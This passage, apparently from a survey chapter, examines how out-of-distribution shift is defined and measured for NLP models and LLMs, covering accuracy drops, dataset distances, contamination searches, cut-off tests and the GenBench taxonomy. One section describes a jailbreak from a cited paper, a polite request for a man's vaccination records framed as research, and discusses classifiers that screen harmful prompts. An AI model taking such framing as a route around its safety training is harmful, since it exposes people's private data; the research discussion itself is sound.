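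A drop in accuracy can also have causes other than the shift. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) compares two ways of calculating it. Let *a*<sub>ST</sub> be the score of a model trained on a source dataset *S* and tested on a target dataset *T*, with *a*<sub>SS</sub> and *a*<sub>TT</sub> as the scores of models trained and tested on the same dataset. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
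\text{source drop}&=a_{SS}-a_{ST}\\
\text{target drop}&=a_{TT}-a_{ST}\\
\text{source drop}&=(a_{SS}-a_{TT})+\text{target drop}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on its own dataset and 60% on a new one. If a model trained on the new dataset would score only 62% there, 28 of the 30 lost points come from the new dataset being harder, and the other two come from training on different data. The third rule of BOSS uses the source drop, which is the full 30 points here.

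For fine-tuned models, the correlation between the source drop and the difference *a*<sub>SS</sub> − *a*<sub>TT</sub> was 0.91 for entailment, 0.86 for question answering and 0.53 for sentiment. Some correlation is inevitable because the source drop includes this difference. Still, for entailment and question answering, a large source drop seems to indicate mainly that the second dataset is harder.

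Adversarial datasets make the problem worse. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DynaSent as a dataset built with adversarial methods to collect examples that ordinary sentiment models might misclassify. Low accuracy on DynaSent was therefore intended and can't be used to measure the dataset's distance from Amazon reviews. DynaSent also has three labels and IMDb only two, so if the labels are balanced, random guessing would get about 33% right on DynaSent and 50% on IMDb. This difference doesn't explain a 45-point gap, but it means the two accuracies are not on the same scale.

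On AdvCivil, the mix of labels may matter more than the wording. Yuan and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned on Civil Comments, with these results:

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, without examples | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 89.7% | 20.2% |

The two rows are almost mirror images, as they would be if T0-3B labelled nearly everything toxic, LLaMA labelled nearly everything benign, and about 10% of Civil Comments but 80% of AdvCivil were toxic. If so, AdvCivil involves a large label shift as well as adversarial wording, and a model can gain or lose many points just by answering "toxic" more often.

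This could also explain a strange result in the paper. Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of their models, varying the size, the amount of data and the length of training, and found that versions that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. They suggest that these versions did better on Civil Comments by relying more on misleading cues, which the adversarial changes removed. But a growing tendency to answer "benign" would produce the same pattern, because that answer is usually right on Civil Comments and usually wrong on AdvCivil. Reporting accuracy separately for toxic and benign comments would help to distinguish the two explanations.

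In the entailment tests, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as ID accuracy improved. In most other tasks, it rose throughout, sometimes slowly at first. The drop in accuracy from one dataset to another therefore depends on the model and its stage of training, and is not a fixed property of the pair.

### Distances that don't need task labels

Researchers can instead measure the distance between two collections of text without looking at performance on the task. The proxy A-distance relies on a classifier trained to tell the datasets apart. One mixes equal numbers of texts from both, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its error rate *e* on the rest. The distance is

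$$d_A=2(1-2e)$$

If the classifier can only guess, *e* is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If *e* is 0.25, the distance is 1. A perfect classifier gives the maximum distance, 2.

Pairs of text datasets can easily come close to the maximum proxy A-distance. The bag-of-words oracle of Arora and colleagues had an AUROC of 99.8% on two pairs, SST-2/Yelp and SNLI/RTE. If its scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, its error rate would be about 2%, giving a distance of about 1.9 for each pair. Yet task accuracy rose slightly from SST-2 to Yelp and fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE. When a few words are enough to identify the source dataset, the proxy A-distance can't distinguish a harmless shift from a damaging one.

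A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues is often cited as a reason to use such distances. It limits the error ε<sub>T</sub> on a target dataset in terms of the error ε<sub>S</sub> on the source:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}d+\lambda$$

Here *h* is the task classifier, *d* is a divergence for which the proxy A-distance is a practical stand-in, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single available classifier can achieve on the two datasets. With *d* = 1.9, the theorem allows the error to rise by 95 percentage points or more, but doesn't predict that the error will rise.

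Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the datasets through a kernel *k*, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. If *x* and *x*′ come from dataset *P*, and *z* and *z*′ from dataset *Q*,

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

MMD is zero when texts are on average as similar across the datasets as within them. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with −1 and 1 equally common in *P* and −3 and 3 equally common in *Q*. With the kernel *k*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, MMD compares only the means, which are both zero, so MMD is zero. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2), MMD² is about 0.93. Like the first kernel, the similarity measure in BOSS misses differences in spread, because it reduces each dataset to its average embedding.

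### How well do distances predict losses?

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested 12 measures on 130 combinations of training and test domains. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on one domain and recorded how much its performance fell on another. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with that fall.

| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
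|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The Jensen–Shannon and Rényi divergences in this comparison use only word frequencies, but they did about as well as measures based on neural embeddings, and better on sentiment. No measure was best for all three tasks. For finding names, changing the MMD kernel more than halved the correlation. Kashyap and colleagues call the proxy A-distance a reliable indicator and cosine distance an unreliable one. Their judgment of cosine distance raises some doubt about BOSS, which also compares embeddings by cosine, although it averages them first.

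If the reported correlations are ordinary linear ones, the best measure accounts for about 23% of the variation in performance losses on part-of-speech tagging, 25% on finding names and 51% on sentiment. That may help a developer decide which of several new domains to check first, but it is too weak to replace testing on labelled examples.

The results for sentiment also don't carry over to other tasks. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* reports correlations between Jensen–Shannon divergence and both kinds of drop in fine-tuned models:

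| Task | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Entailment | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 |

One plausible reason is that sentiment depends heavily on individual words. A model that has never seen "undercooked" may miss a criticism that uses it, and a measure based on word frequencies will pick up that the word is new. Entailment depends more on how two sentences relate, which word frequencies don't capture.

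Kashyap and colleagues also questioned whether a dataset is a sensible unit to measure. They calculated silhouette coefficients, which compare a text's average distance *a* from the other texts in its dataset with its average distance *b* from the nearest other dataset:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means that the datasets form separate clusters, and a negative value means that the text is closer to another dataset than to its own. Nearly all the averages were negative or close to zero. With cosine distance, for example, they were −0.18 for part-of-speech tagging and −0.20 for sentiment. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that one dataset is not one domain, and suggest defining domains by clustering the texts instead. A classifier can still tell two datasets apart almost perfectly, because it can rely on a few revealing words, while an average distance reflects the whole embedding.

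### New features and changed correlations

All these measures give one number, which can't show what kind of shift has occurred. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose two. They assume that some features determine the label in the same way in both datasets, and they measure changes in the remaining features, *z*. If *p* and *q* are the training and test distributions, then

$$\begin{aligned}
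D_{\text{div}}&=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz\\
D_{\text{cor}}&=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz
\end{aligned}$$

The set 𝒮 contains features that occur in only one of the distributions, and 𝒯 contains features that occur in both. Diversity shift, *D*<sub>div</sub>, therefore measures how much is new or missing. If 20% of test reviews and no training reviews are about musicals, and all other genres occur in both sets, the diversity shift in genre is 0.1. Correlation shift, *D*<sub>cor</sub>, measures how much the relationship between shared features and the label differs between the distributions. Both range from 0 to 1.

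This division differs from the one between semantic and background shift. Ye and colleagues assume that the classes and their proportions stay the same, so their scheme does not cover new classes. Their two measures divide what others might call background shift, including the case where genre helps to predict whether a review is positive.

One test of the measures used images of handwritten digits whose colours were related to their labels. When the strength of that relationship changed from 0.1 in training to 0.9 in testing, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift was 0. MMD was only 0.01, because it doesn't use labels and the images as a whole had hardly changed. When the relationship stayed the same but blue was added to the test images, the diversity shift was 0.93, the correlation shift was 0 and MMD was 1.00.

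The distinction also affected which training methods worked. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Three methods ranked above ordinary training on the datasets dominated by diversity shift, and two others did so on those dominated by correlation shift. Ye and colleagues warn that a larger shift on either measure doesn't mean generalising will be harder. They intend the measures to indicate which methods are likely to work.

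This method would probably have the same limitation as the proxy A-distance when applied to pairs of text datasets. Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts by training a network to tell the two datasets apart and then examining the features it has learned. If a handful of words identifies the source of almost every text, those features will hardly overlap between the datasets, so the diversity shift will be close to 1 and the correlation shift close to 0, whatever else has changed.

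### Splitting one corpus

A researcher can avoid many accidental differences by drawing both halves of the test from one corpus. MNLI contains such a split. Its premises come from ten genres, and people wrote hypotheses for all of them under the same instructions. The training set covers five genres. The "matched" test set uses new pairs from those five, and the "mismatched" set uses pairs from the other five. Because the labels and the method of writing hypotheses stay the same, a difference in accuracy is much easier to attribute to genre than a difference between SNLI and RTE would be.

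Yang and colleagues count the mismatched set as OOD for a model trained on MNLI. Yuan and colleagues exclude it because they consider the two sets too similar. But stable accuracy on the mismatched pairs is also informative, because it indicates that a change of genre does little harm to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar result in 2020 with telephone and letter pairs. A benchmark that excludes such cases can't show which changes models have learned to handle.

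Splitting a corpus also lets a researcher choose the kind of shift. Imagine 4,000 movie reviews, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews each of documentaries and horror films. To create a diversity shift, one trains on all the documentary reviews and tests on all the horror reviews. To create a correlation shift, one divides the same reviews like this:

| Reviews | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
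| Positive, documentary | 900 | 100 |
| Negative, documentary | 100 | 900 |
| Positive, horror | 100 | 900 |
| Negative, horror | 900 | 100 |

If genre is the only feature in *z*, the first split has a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0, while the second has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.8. A classifier that learned only "documentaries are good and horror films are bad" would be right on 90% of the second split's training set and 10% of its test set. A random split of the same 4,000 reviews would give a baseline with almost no shift. The researcher could also train a model on part of each test set to calculate the target drop. Documentary and horror reviews might still differ in length, but the researcher could match them for length before splitting.

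Dimitriadis and colleagues automated something similar for tables of numerical and categorical data. They remove a compact, connected region from the middle of a dataset, train on what remains and test on the removed part. They count a test on many small, scattered holes as ID, because a model can fill them in from nearby examples. The test becomes OOD when the hole is about as wide as the patterns the model has to learn. By analogy, withholding a few reviews of each film would be an ID test, while withholding a whole genre might be OOD.

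An evolutionary search then moves the hole to make the task harder for a set of models. It produced progressively harder splits of 40 datasets. Like the third BOSS rule, this selects data by how badly models do. However, the search can only choose which region to remove, so it can't make the task harder by changing the labels or adding adversarial examples. The method is also limited to variation that the corpus already contains, so splitting a movie-review corpus can't show how a model would handle tweets. A "connected region" is also less clearly defined for text, and the result would depend on the embeddings used to decide which texts are close together.

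## What is out of distribution for a model trained on much of the web?

In most of the tests so far, researchers fine-tuned a model on one labelled dataset and treated that dataset as ID. But people mostly use large language models (LLMs) without fine-tuning. They describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model relies on what it learned from an enormous collection of text, so no single dataset obviously counts as ID.

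When Yuan and colleagues ran LLMs on BOSS, their benchmark for OOD generalisation, they warned that it is unclear which datasets are OOD for models that may have been pretrained on the same public text. They regarded only shift over time as confirmed, and testing it requires data released after a model's training data ends. The table shows accuracy on their sentiment datasets for a small model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which they did not fine-tune.

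| Test data | Label in BOSS | Small fine-tuned model | gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | With Amazon examples | With examples from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ID | 90.9% | 85.6% | 87.8% | – |
| DynaSent | OOD | 47.4% | 74.5% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| SemEval | OOD | 49.9% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| SST | OOD | 75.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

The small model's accuracy on the three OOD datasets was on average 33 points below its accuracy on Amazon. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which was given no examples from any dataset in its prompt, the gap was still 12 points. The three datasets may be harder, or gpt-3.5-turbo's pretraining data may have contained more product reviews, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

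### Four possible references

The pretraining data are one possible reference. The data for post-training, in which an LLM learns from instructions, conversations and judgements of its answers, are another. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the training data of OLMo 2, an LLM whose developers published them. The pretraining data alone combine seven kinds of text: web pages, two sets of scientific papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and general program code. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes such a mixture as

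$$P_{\text{pre}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j P_j$$

where α<sub>j</sub> is the share of source *j*. A small share can still be a lot of text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 read 4 trillion tokens. If movie reviews made up one token in 100,000, it read 40 million tokens of them, equal to about two million excerpts the length of those in SST-2. A cut-off on probability might count movie reviews as OOD for this model, although it would have read far more of them than any classifier fine-tuned on SST-2.

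The examples in a prompt are a third possible reference. Zhao's monograph compares them to a tiny dataset from the target task. They can convey a labelling rule or an output format, but they can also mislead if they are unrepresentative. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, taking the examples from the test dataset instead of the Amazon dataset changed gpt-3.5-turbo's sentiment accuracy by less than two points. On NewsQA, a question-answering dataset, using examples from the test dataset raised the score from 50.4 to 56.6, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answers the dataset contains. A fourth reference is the set of requests that an application is meant to handle.

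Suppose someone gives an LLM five labelled movie reviews and then one of these inputs:

| Input | Relative to pretraining data | Relative to post-training data | Relative to the prompt's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of a novel | ID | ID, if they include reviews | OOD in topic |
| A request for a poem about autumn | ID | ID | OOD |
| A review of a film released last week | ID in style, but about an unknown film | The same | ID |
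| A harmful request disguised as fiction | ID in language | OOD, if safety training had few like it | OOD |

The last row is based on *At the Edge of Understanding*, by Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They suggest that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) may have a familiar meaning for the base model but be rare in the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse.

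### Training on a known corpus

One way to avoid the uncertainty is to train a small model on data that the experimenter knows completely. Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then tested it on stories with typos. They examined its internal states with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state *x* as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary *D*. It learns to minimise

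$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many features. When every word contained a typo, the model's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

The design depends on TinyStories containing no typos. The researchers expected this because GPT-4 wrote the stories, but they don't report checking it. The assumption is plausible, and a spell-checker could test it.

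The OOD label is much less plausible for the larger models in the same paper. The researchers also put typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and called the results OOD for models trained on web-scale text. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. These are real weaknesses, but people misspell words all over the web, so typos are hardly OOD relative to pretraining. For GPT-4o mini, raising the share of words with typos from 5% to 75% lowered accuracy by only another 6.1 points, less than the first 5% did. One possible reason is that a single typo can disrupt the recall of a memorised question. On a version of MMLU designed to avoid memorised questions, the researchers found similar but somewhat smaller effects.

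Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler setup in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the model had to reason by chain of thought, writing out the intermediate string before the answer.

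| Condition | Example of training problems | Example of test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% |
| New combination | Rotate, rotate; rotate, shift; shift, rotate | Shift, shift | 0.01% |
| Partly unseen operations | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% |
| Unseen operations | Rotate, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% |

The new combination does not count as OOD in their scheme, since the model has practised both operations, but the model fails on it almost as completely. In the training examples shown in the last two rows, the final answer always equals the input, because rotating twice by 13 places restores the original string. A model could learn to copy the input, which makes the results in those rows less surprising.

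How well a model generalises also depends on whether one grades its answers or its intermediate steps. A model trained only on "rotate, shift" and tested on "shift, rotate" got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so the model could follow the order it was trained on and still reach the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

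$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Training on four-letter strings and testing on five-letter ones gives Δ = 1. The bound then allows a loss of at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. Replacing the strings with Shakespeare would give the same Δ. The experiments themselves use separate measures for changes in task, length and format.

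The model failed on unseen problems, but it quickly learned them when they made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. This may be the most useful result for web-trained models, because it suggests that a kind of text could make a task familiar to an LLM even if it is a tiny part of the training data. An outsider could easily overlook that text.

Known-corpus experiments are the cleanest of the three strategies, but their conclusions are hard to apply to commercial models. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same strings, which those models could at first answer only at random. This makes the new problems OOD relative to the fine-tuning data. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a legal question or a mathematical proof is OOD for a model with undisclosed training data.

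### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

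They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB of text. An LLM then judged whether the training examples most similar to each test item were semantic duplicates of it. They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The filters that developers normally use to remove test items caught few of these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

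Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy on that half from 66% to about 86%, and accuracy on the other half rose by the same amount. Accuracy stayed at about 28% on a related benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the gains don't transfer, because the model was close to guessing on it. Fine-tuning on duplicates of MBPP items did raise accuracy on a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

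A more realistic experiment took half of the items in MuSR and added four duplicates of each to 10,000 training examples, matching the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. In all three models, accuracy on the other half ended 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. So training on part of a benchmark can make the rest easier, as one would expect if the whole benchmark had become in-distribution.

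Training on the non-duplicate corpus texts whose embeddings were closest to MuSR changed accuracy by less than three points. This is another reason to doubt that a similarity score such as the one in BOSS can identify OOD data by itself.

Finding duplicates is much more informative than finding none, because the search can miss many of them. If a test item has 10 duplicates in the full pretraining data, a 1% sample has about a 90% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of containing none of them. With 100 duplicates, the chance is still 37%. The LLM judge also missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate in a manual check.

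Even a perfect search would show only whether a text is in the training data, and a text that is absent can still be in-distribution. For example, a new review from a website that supplied a million training reviews would be in-distribution even though the search would find no copy of it.

When a model's training data isn't public, researchers sometimes search a substitute corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses Dolma, an open corpus, to estimate how often Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 encountered particular names, but acknowledges that Dolma's overlap with their actual training data is unknown. *OODBench*, the benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports negligible overlap in meaning between its data and the training data of open-source models. For closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect, its evidence is that they perform worse on the OOD data,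 which could also mean that those data are harder.

### Text written after the cut-off

Yuan and colleagues' recommended strategy needs no access to the training data, because a model whose data end in June can't have read a text first written in July. Language also changes enough to matter. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models pretrained on one year's text predict text from nearby years better than text from distant ones, and that they do worse on text written after that year than on text written before it.

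The cut-off date has to be right, though. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that training data often end well before a model's release and that many models have several partial cut-offs, probably from different stages of training. A text could therefore be newer than the pretraining data but not the post-training data. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses 1 May 2026 as its cut-off, and 254 of its 23,777 puzzles appeared on or after that date. Those 254 are newer than the training data of only six of the nine models tested, and only 56 of them are in the evaluation set. The paper also warns that a change in accuracy could reflect a change in how hard the puzzles are.

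Accuracy can fall after the training cut-off simply because a model lacks newer facts. *TiEBe* (2025) asks models about notable events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, for which most models also refused to answer more often. A model without data on who won last month's election may still interpret the question and a news report about the result correctly.

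Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, show that the way researchers write the questions can determine whether accuracy falls. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months and had an LLM turn theorems from them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models with different cut-offs did 2.2 points better on average on problems from later papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

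The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers. On one set, three models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cut-off. On another, with three different models, it fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The papers were equally new in the fill-in-the-blank and problem-solving tests, so their dates alone can't explain the difference. Having read a sentence before helps a model fill in a blank in it, but apparently doesn't help it solve a new problem based on the theorem.

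Zhang and colleagues checked this on 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the LLM-written problems. They therefore warn that stable accuracy doesn't prove a benchmark is free of contamination (test material in the training data). They can't fully explain why accuracy rose after the cut-off, but suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results.

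Cut-off tests are a good defence against memorisation if the dates are reliable and nobody has copied older material. They are a weaker test of OOD generalisation than Yuan and colleagues implied, because a later date doesn't guarantee a large shift or identify what has changed. A theorem posted in July might use the same methods as one posted in May, and next month's movie reviews will mostly resemble last month's.

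### Harmful prompts as a new kind of dataset pair

Dataset pairs have returned in tests of classifiers that screen prompts before an LLM answers them. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as OOD relative to a collection of safe instructions. They describe adversarial prompts as OOD by definition, because such prompts must deviate from natural language. But one of the successful jailbreaks that Suresh and colleagues print is written in fluent, ordinary language and is harmful because of what it asks for. It politely requests a man's vaccination records, presenting the request as part of a research project.

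Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead use their classifier's training data as the reference. They trained the classifier on harmful and safe prompts from WildGuardMix and tested it on that dataset and seven others without further training. They say these tests cover "distribution shifts", among other variations. A harmful prompt from WildGuardMix is ID in their test, but Ganguly and colleagues would call it OOD.

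The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 86.3 on WildGuardMix. It scored higher on four of the other datasets, between 93.7 and 98.4, and lower on Aegis (84.1), OpenAI Moderation (69.5) and ToxicChat (64.9). No dataset can be closer to WildGuardMix than WildGuardMix itself, so at least some of the differences must have another source, such as how obvious the harm is.

The datasets could differ in the type of harm, for instance if one focuses on weapons and another on insults. They could differ in style, with plain requests in one and elaborate role-play in another. They could also differ in labelling policy. Suppose one dataset labels "Write a rude speech for my brother's birthday" as harmful and another labels it safe. A classifier that has learned the first policy perfectly will be marked wrong on the same prompt in the second dataset. This is a concept shift, and greater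 familiarity with the wording would not help.

The share of harmful prompts in a dataset also affects the score. Mohammad and Bayazıt average the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes. For a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, this average is 90 if half the prompts are harmful, but about 71 if 5% are, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. A difference of 20 points between two datasets could therefore come from the mix of labels alone. As with AdvCivil, reporting the two error rates separately would reveal this, and having the same people relabel a sample from both datasets would show how far the policies differ.

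### Drop the distinction or name the reference?

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between ID and OOD is still useful for such models, and Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this doubt as a fundamental objection to their own work. Developers may no longer need models that generalise to OOD tasks, because they can bring every common task into the training data. If a model answers well, its users have little reason to care whether similar examples were in its training data.

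Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that researchers should then state openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data, and that even excellent interpolation between known examples may not amount to OOD generalisation. The reply is strongest for uncommon tasks. A hospital that wants to use a model on its own unusual records can't assume that the developer has covered them, and a high score on a benchmark full of semantic duplicates is weak evidence that the model will work on those records.

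Others keep the distinction but don't define it by the training data. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note that the boundary between ID and OOD has become blurry for models trained on web-scale text. They define a request as ID if a particular agent, an LLM set up to do a limited job, is supposed to handle it. The provider can decide this without knowing anything about the pretraining data, much as the designer of a flight-booking system can.

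Their tests fit the definition less well. For "far" OOD data, they use 20 Newsgroups as the agent's scope and SST-2, MNLI, RTE, IMDB and CLINC150 as requests outside it. No provider is likely to offer an agent for 20 Newsgroups, and the datasets still differ in length and format. They also run "near" tests, where in-scope and out-of-scope requests come from the same dataset. These were considerably harder, and on CLINC150 the detector performed much worse with the smaller of the two models they used. They suggest that the smaller model's internal features were too coarse to separate 150 specific intents.

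Zhao's monograph would put still more into the reference. It describes the distribution behind an LLM benchmark as

$$Q_{\text{eval}}=Q_{\text{prompt}}\times Q_{\text{format}}\times Q_{\text{score}}$$

so a change in the output format or in the person or model that grades the answers can also be a shift. This fits the letter-string experiment, where grading the answer or the steps changed the result from 100% to 0%. But it stretches the term a long way. If a stricter grader makes a test OOD, the word no longer describes only the text that the model receives, and it may be clearer to report a change of grader separately.

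The two views conflict less than they seem to. For a closed model, whether an input is OOD relative to the pretraining data is usually a guess, and the sceptics are right that this matters little when the model has been tested thoroughly on the task at hand. But a bank can decide which questions its assistant should answer and treat the rest as OOD, even if the model has read many similar questions.

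## What would a rigorous definition and test have to specify?

A bank that treats off-topic questions as OOD has decided which inputs count as the reference and what its assistant should do with the rest. Testing the assistant requires a few more decisions. The table lists the five decisions that together give "OOD" a testable meaning.

| What to specify | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The reference distribution, such as the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data or the intended inputs | Two researchers can give the same text opposite labels and both be right |
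| The unit, either one text or a batch | A test may expect a detector to recognise from one text a change that only shows in many |
| What changes and what stays fixed | A detector can succeed by responding to an accidental difference, such as length |
| The correct response, either rejecting the input or handling it | The same rejection counts as a success in one paper and an error in another |
| How often such inputs occur in use | Nobody can work out how many of the detector's warnings will be correct |

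Detectors in published papers usually judge one text at a time rather than a batch. The papers usually don't discuss this choice, but it can matter a lot. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary reviews, and 10% of reviews after a website's audience changes. A single flag is weak evidence that the audience has changed. In a batch of 1,000 reviews, the detector would flag about 50 before the change and about 100 after it. Chance rarely moves either number by more than 20, so a batch of this size is enough to detect the change.

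### A form for describing generalisation tests

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) proposes a scheme that covers some of these items. The paper's project, GenBench, classifies generalisation experiments along five axes and provides an "evaluation card", a form on which authors mark where each experiment belongs.

| Axis | Question | Main categories |
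|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | Practical use, comparison with human cognition, whether the model learned the intended task, fairness |
| Generalisation type | What should the model generalise to? | New combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, tasks, languages, domains, data without misleading cues |
| Shift type | What changes statistically? | Covariate, label, full, assumed |
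| Shift source | Where do the data come from? | Natural datasets, artificial splits of natural data, one generated dataset, only generated data |
| Shift locus | Which stages does the shift separate? | Training and testing, fine-tuning and testing, pretraining and training, pretraining and testing |

A "full" shift changes both the texts and the relationship between texts and labels. An "assumed" shift is one that researchers neither check nor support with earlier work, often because they cannot see a model's training data.

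GenBench uses "label shift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), which others call concept shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Hupkes and colleagues note that adding the product type to the input can turn this into a covariate shift, because the same input then no longer has two conflicting labels.

They also describe the split itself mathematically. They start with a base distribution over texts *x*, labels *y* and some property τ, and define

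$$\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{train}}(x,y)&=p\big(x,y\mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau)=\text{true}\big)\\
p_{\text{test}}(x,y)&=p\big(x,y\mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau)=\text{true}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

If τ is the reviewer, *f*<sub>train</sub> could be true for 900 reviewers and *f*<sub>test</sub> for another 100. Defining the split this way is useful because researchers have to name the property that separates their datasets. They would struggle to name just one for SST-2 and IMDB, which differ in authors, length and source.

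Hupkes and colleagues applied the scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers. Over 30% of the studies concerned new domains, and only 3% were motivated by fairness. Most considered covariate shift. Assumed shifts were unexpectedly common and had become more common, mainly in tests that compared pretraining data with test data. More than 20% of studies with a practical motivation used artificial splits or entirely generated data, so it is doubtful how much they reveal about practical use.

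These figures come from papers with some form of "generalise" or "generalisation" in the title or abstract. The search probably missed most work on OOD detection, and Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that it may have undercounted studies of fairness and of generalisation between languages.

The scheme has had some influence. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), extended the review to over 700 experiments. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* adopts the scheme's definitions of covariate, label and full shift. The ACL Anthology lists two volumes for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*, with 19 papers in 2023 and 14 in 2024. But common practice seems to have changed little. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025)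 reports that most work on generalisation still relies on a single OOD test set per task.

### Rejecting new classes but tolerating new styles

GenBench describes tests in which a model should handle every input. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, specify when a system should reject an input and when it should not. They want an image classifier to reject new classes but accept familiar classes in a new style, and they divide the test images into four groups:

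- "training ID" images come from the same source as the training data;
- "covariate-shifted ID" images show familiar classes in a different style;
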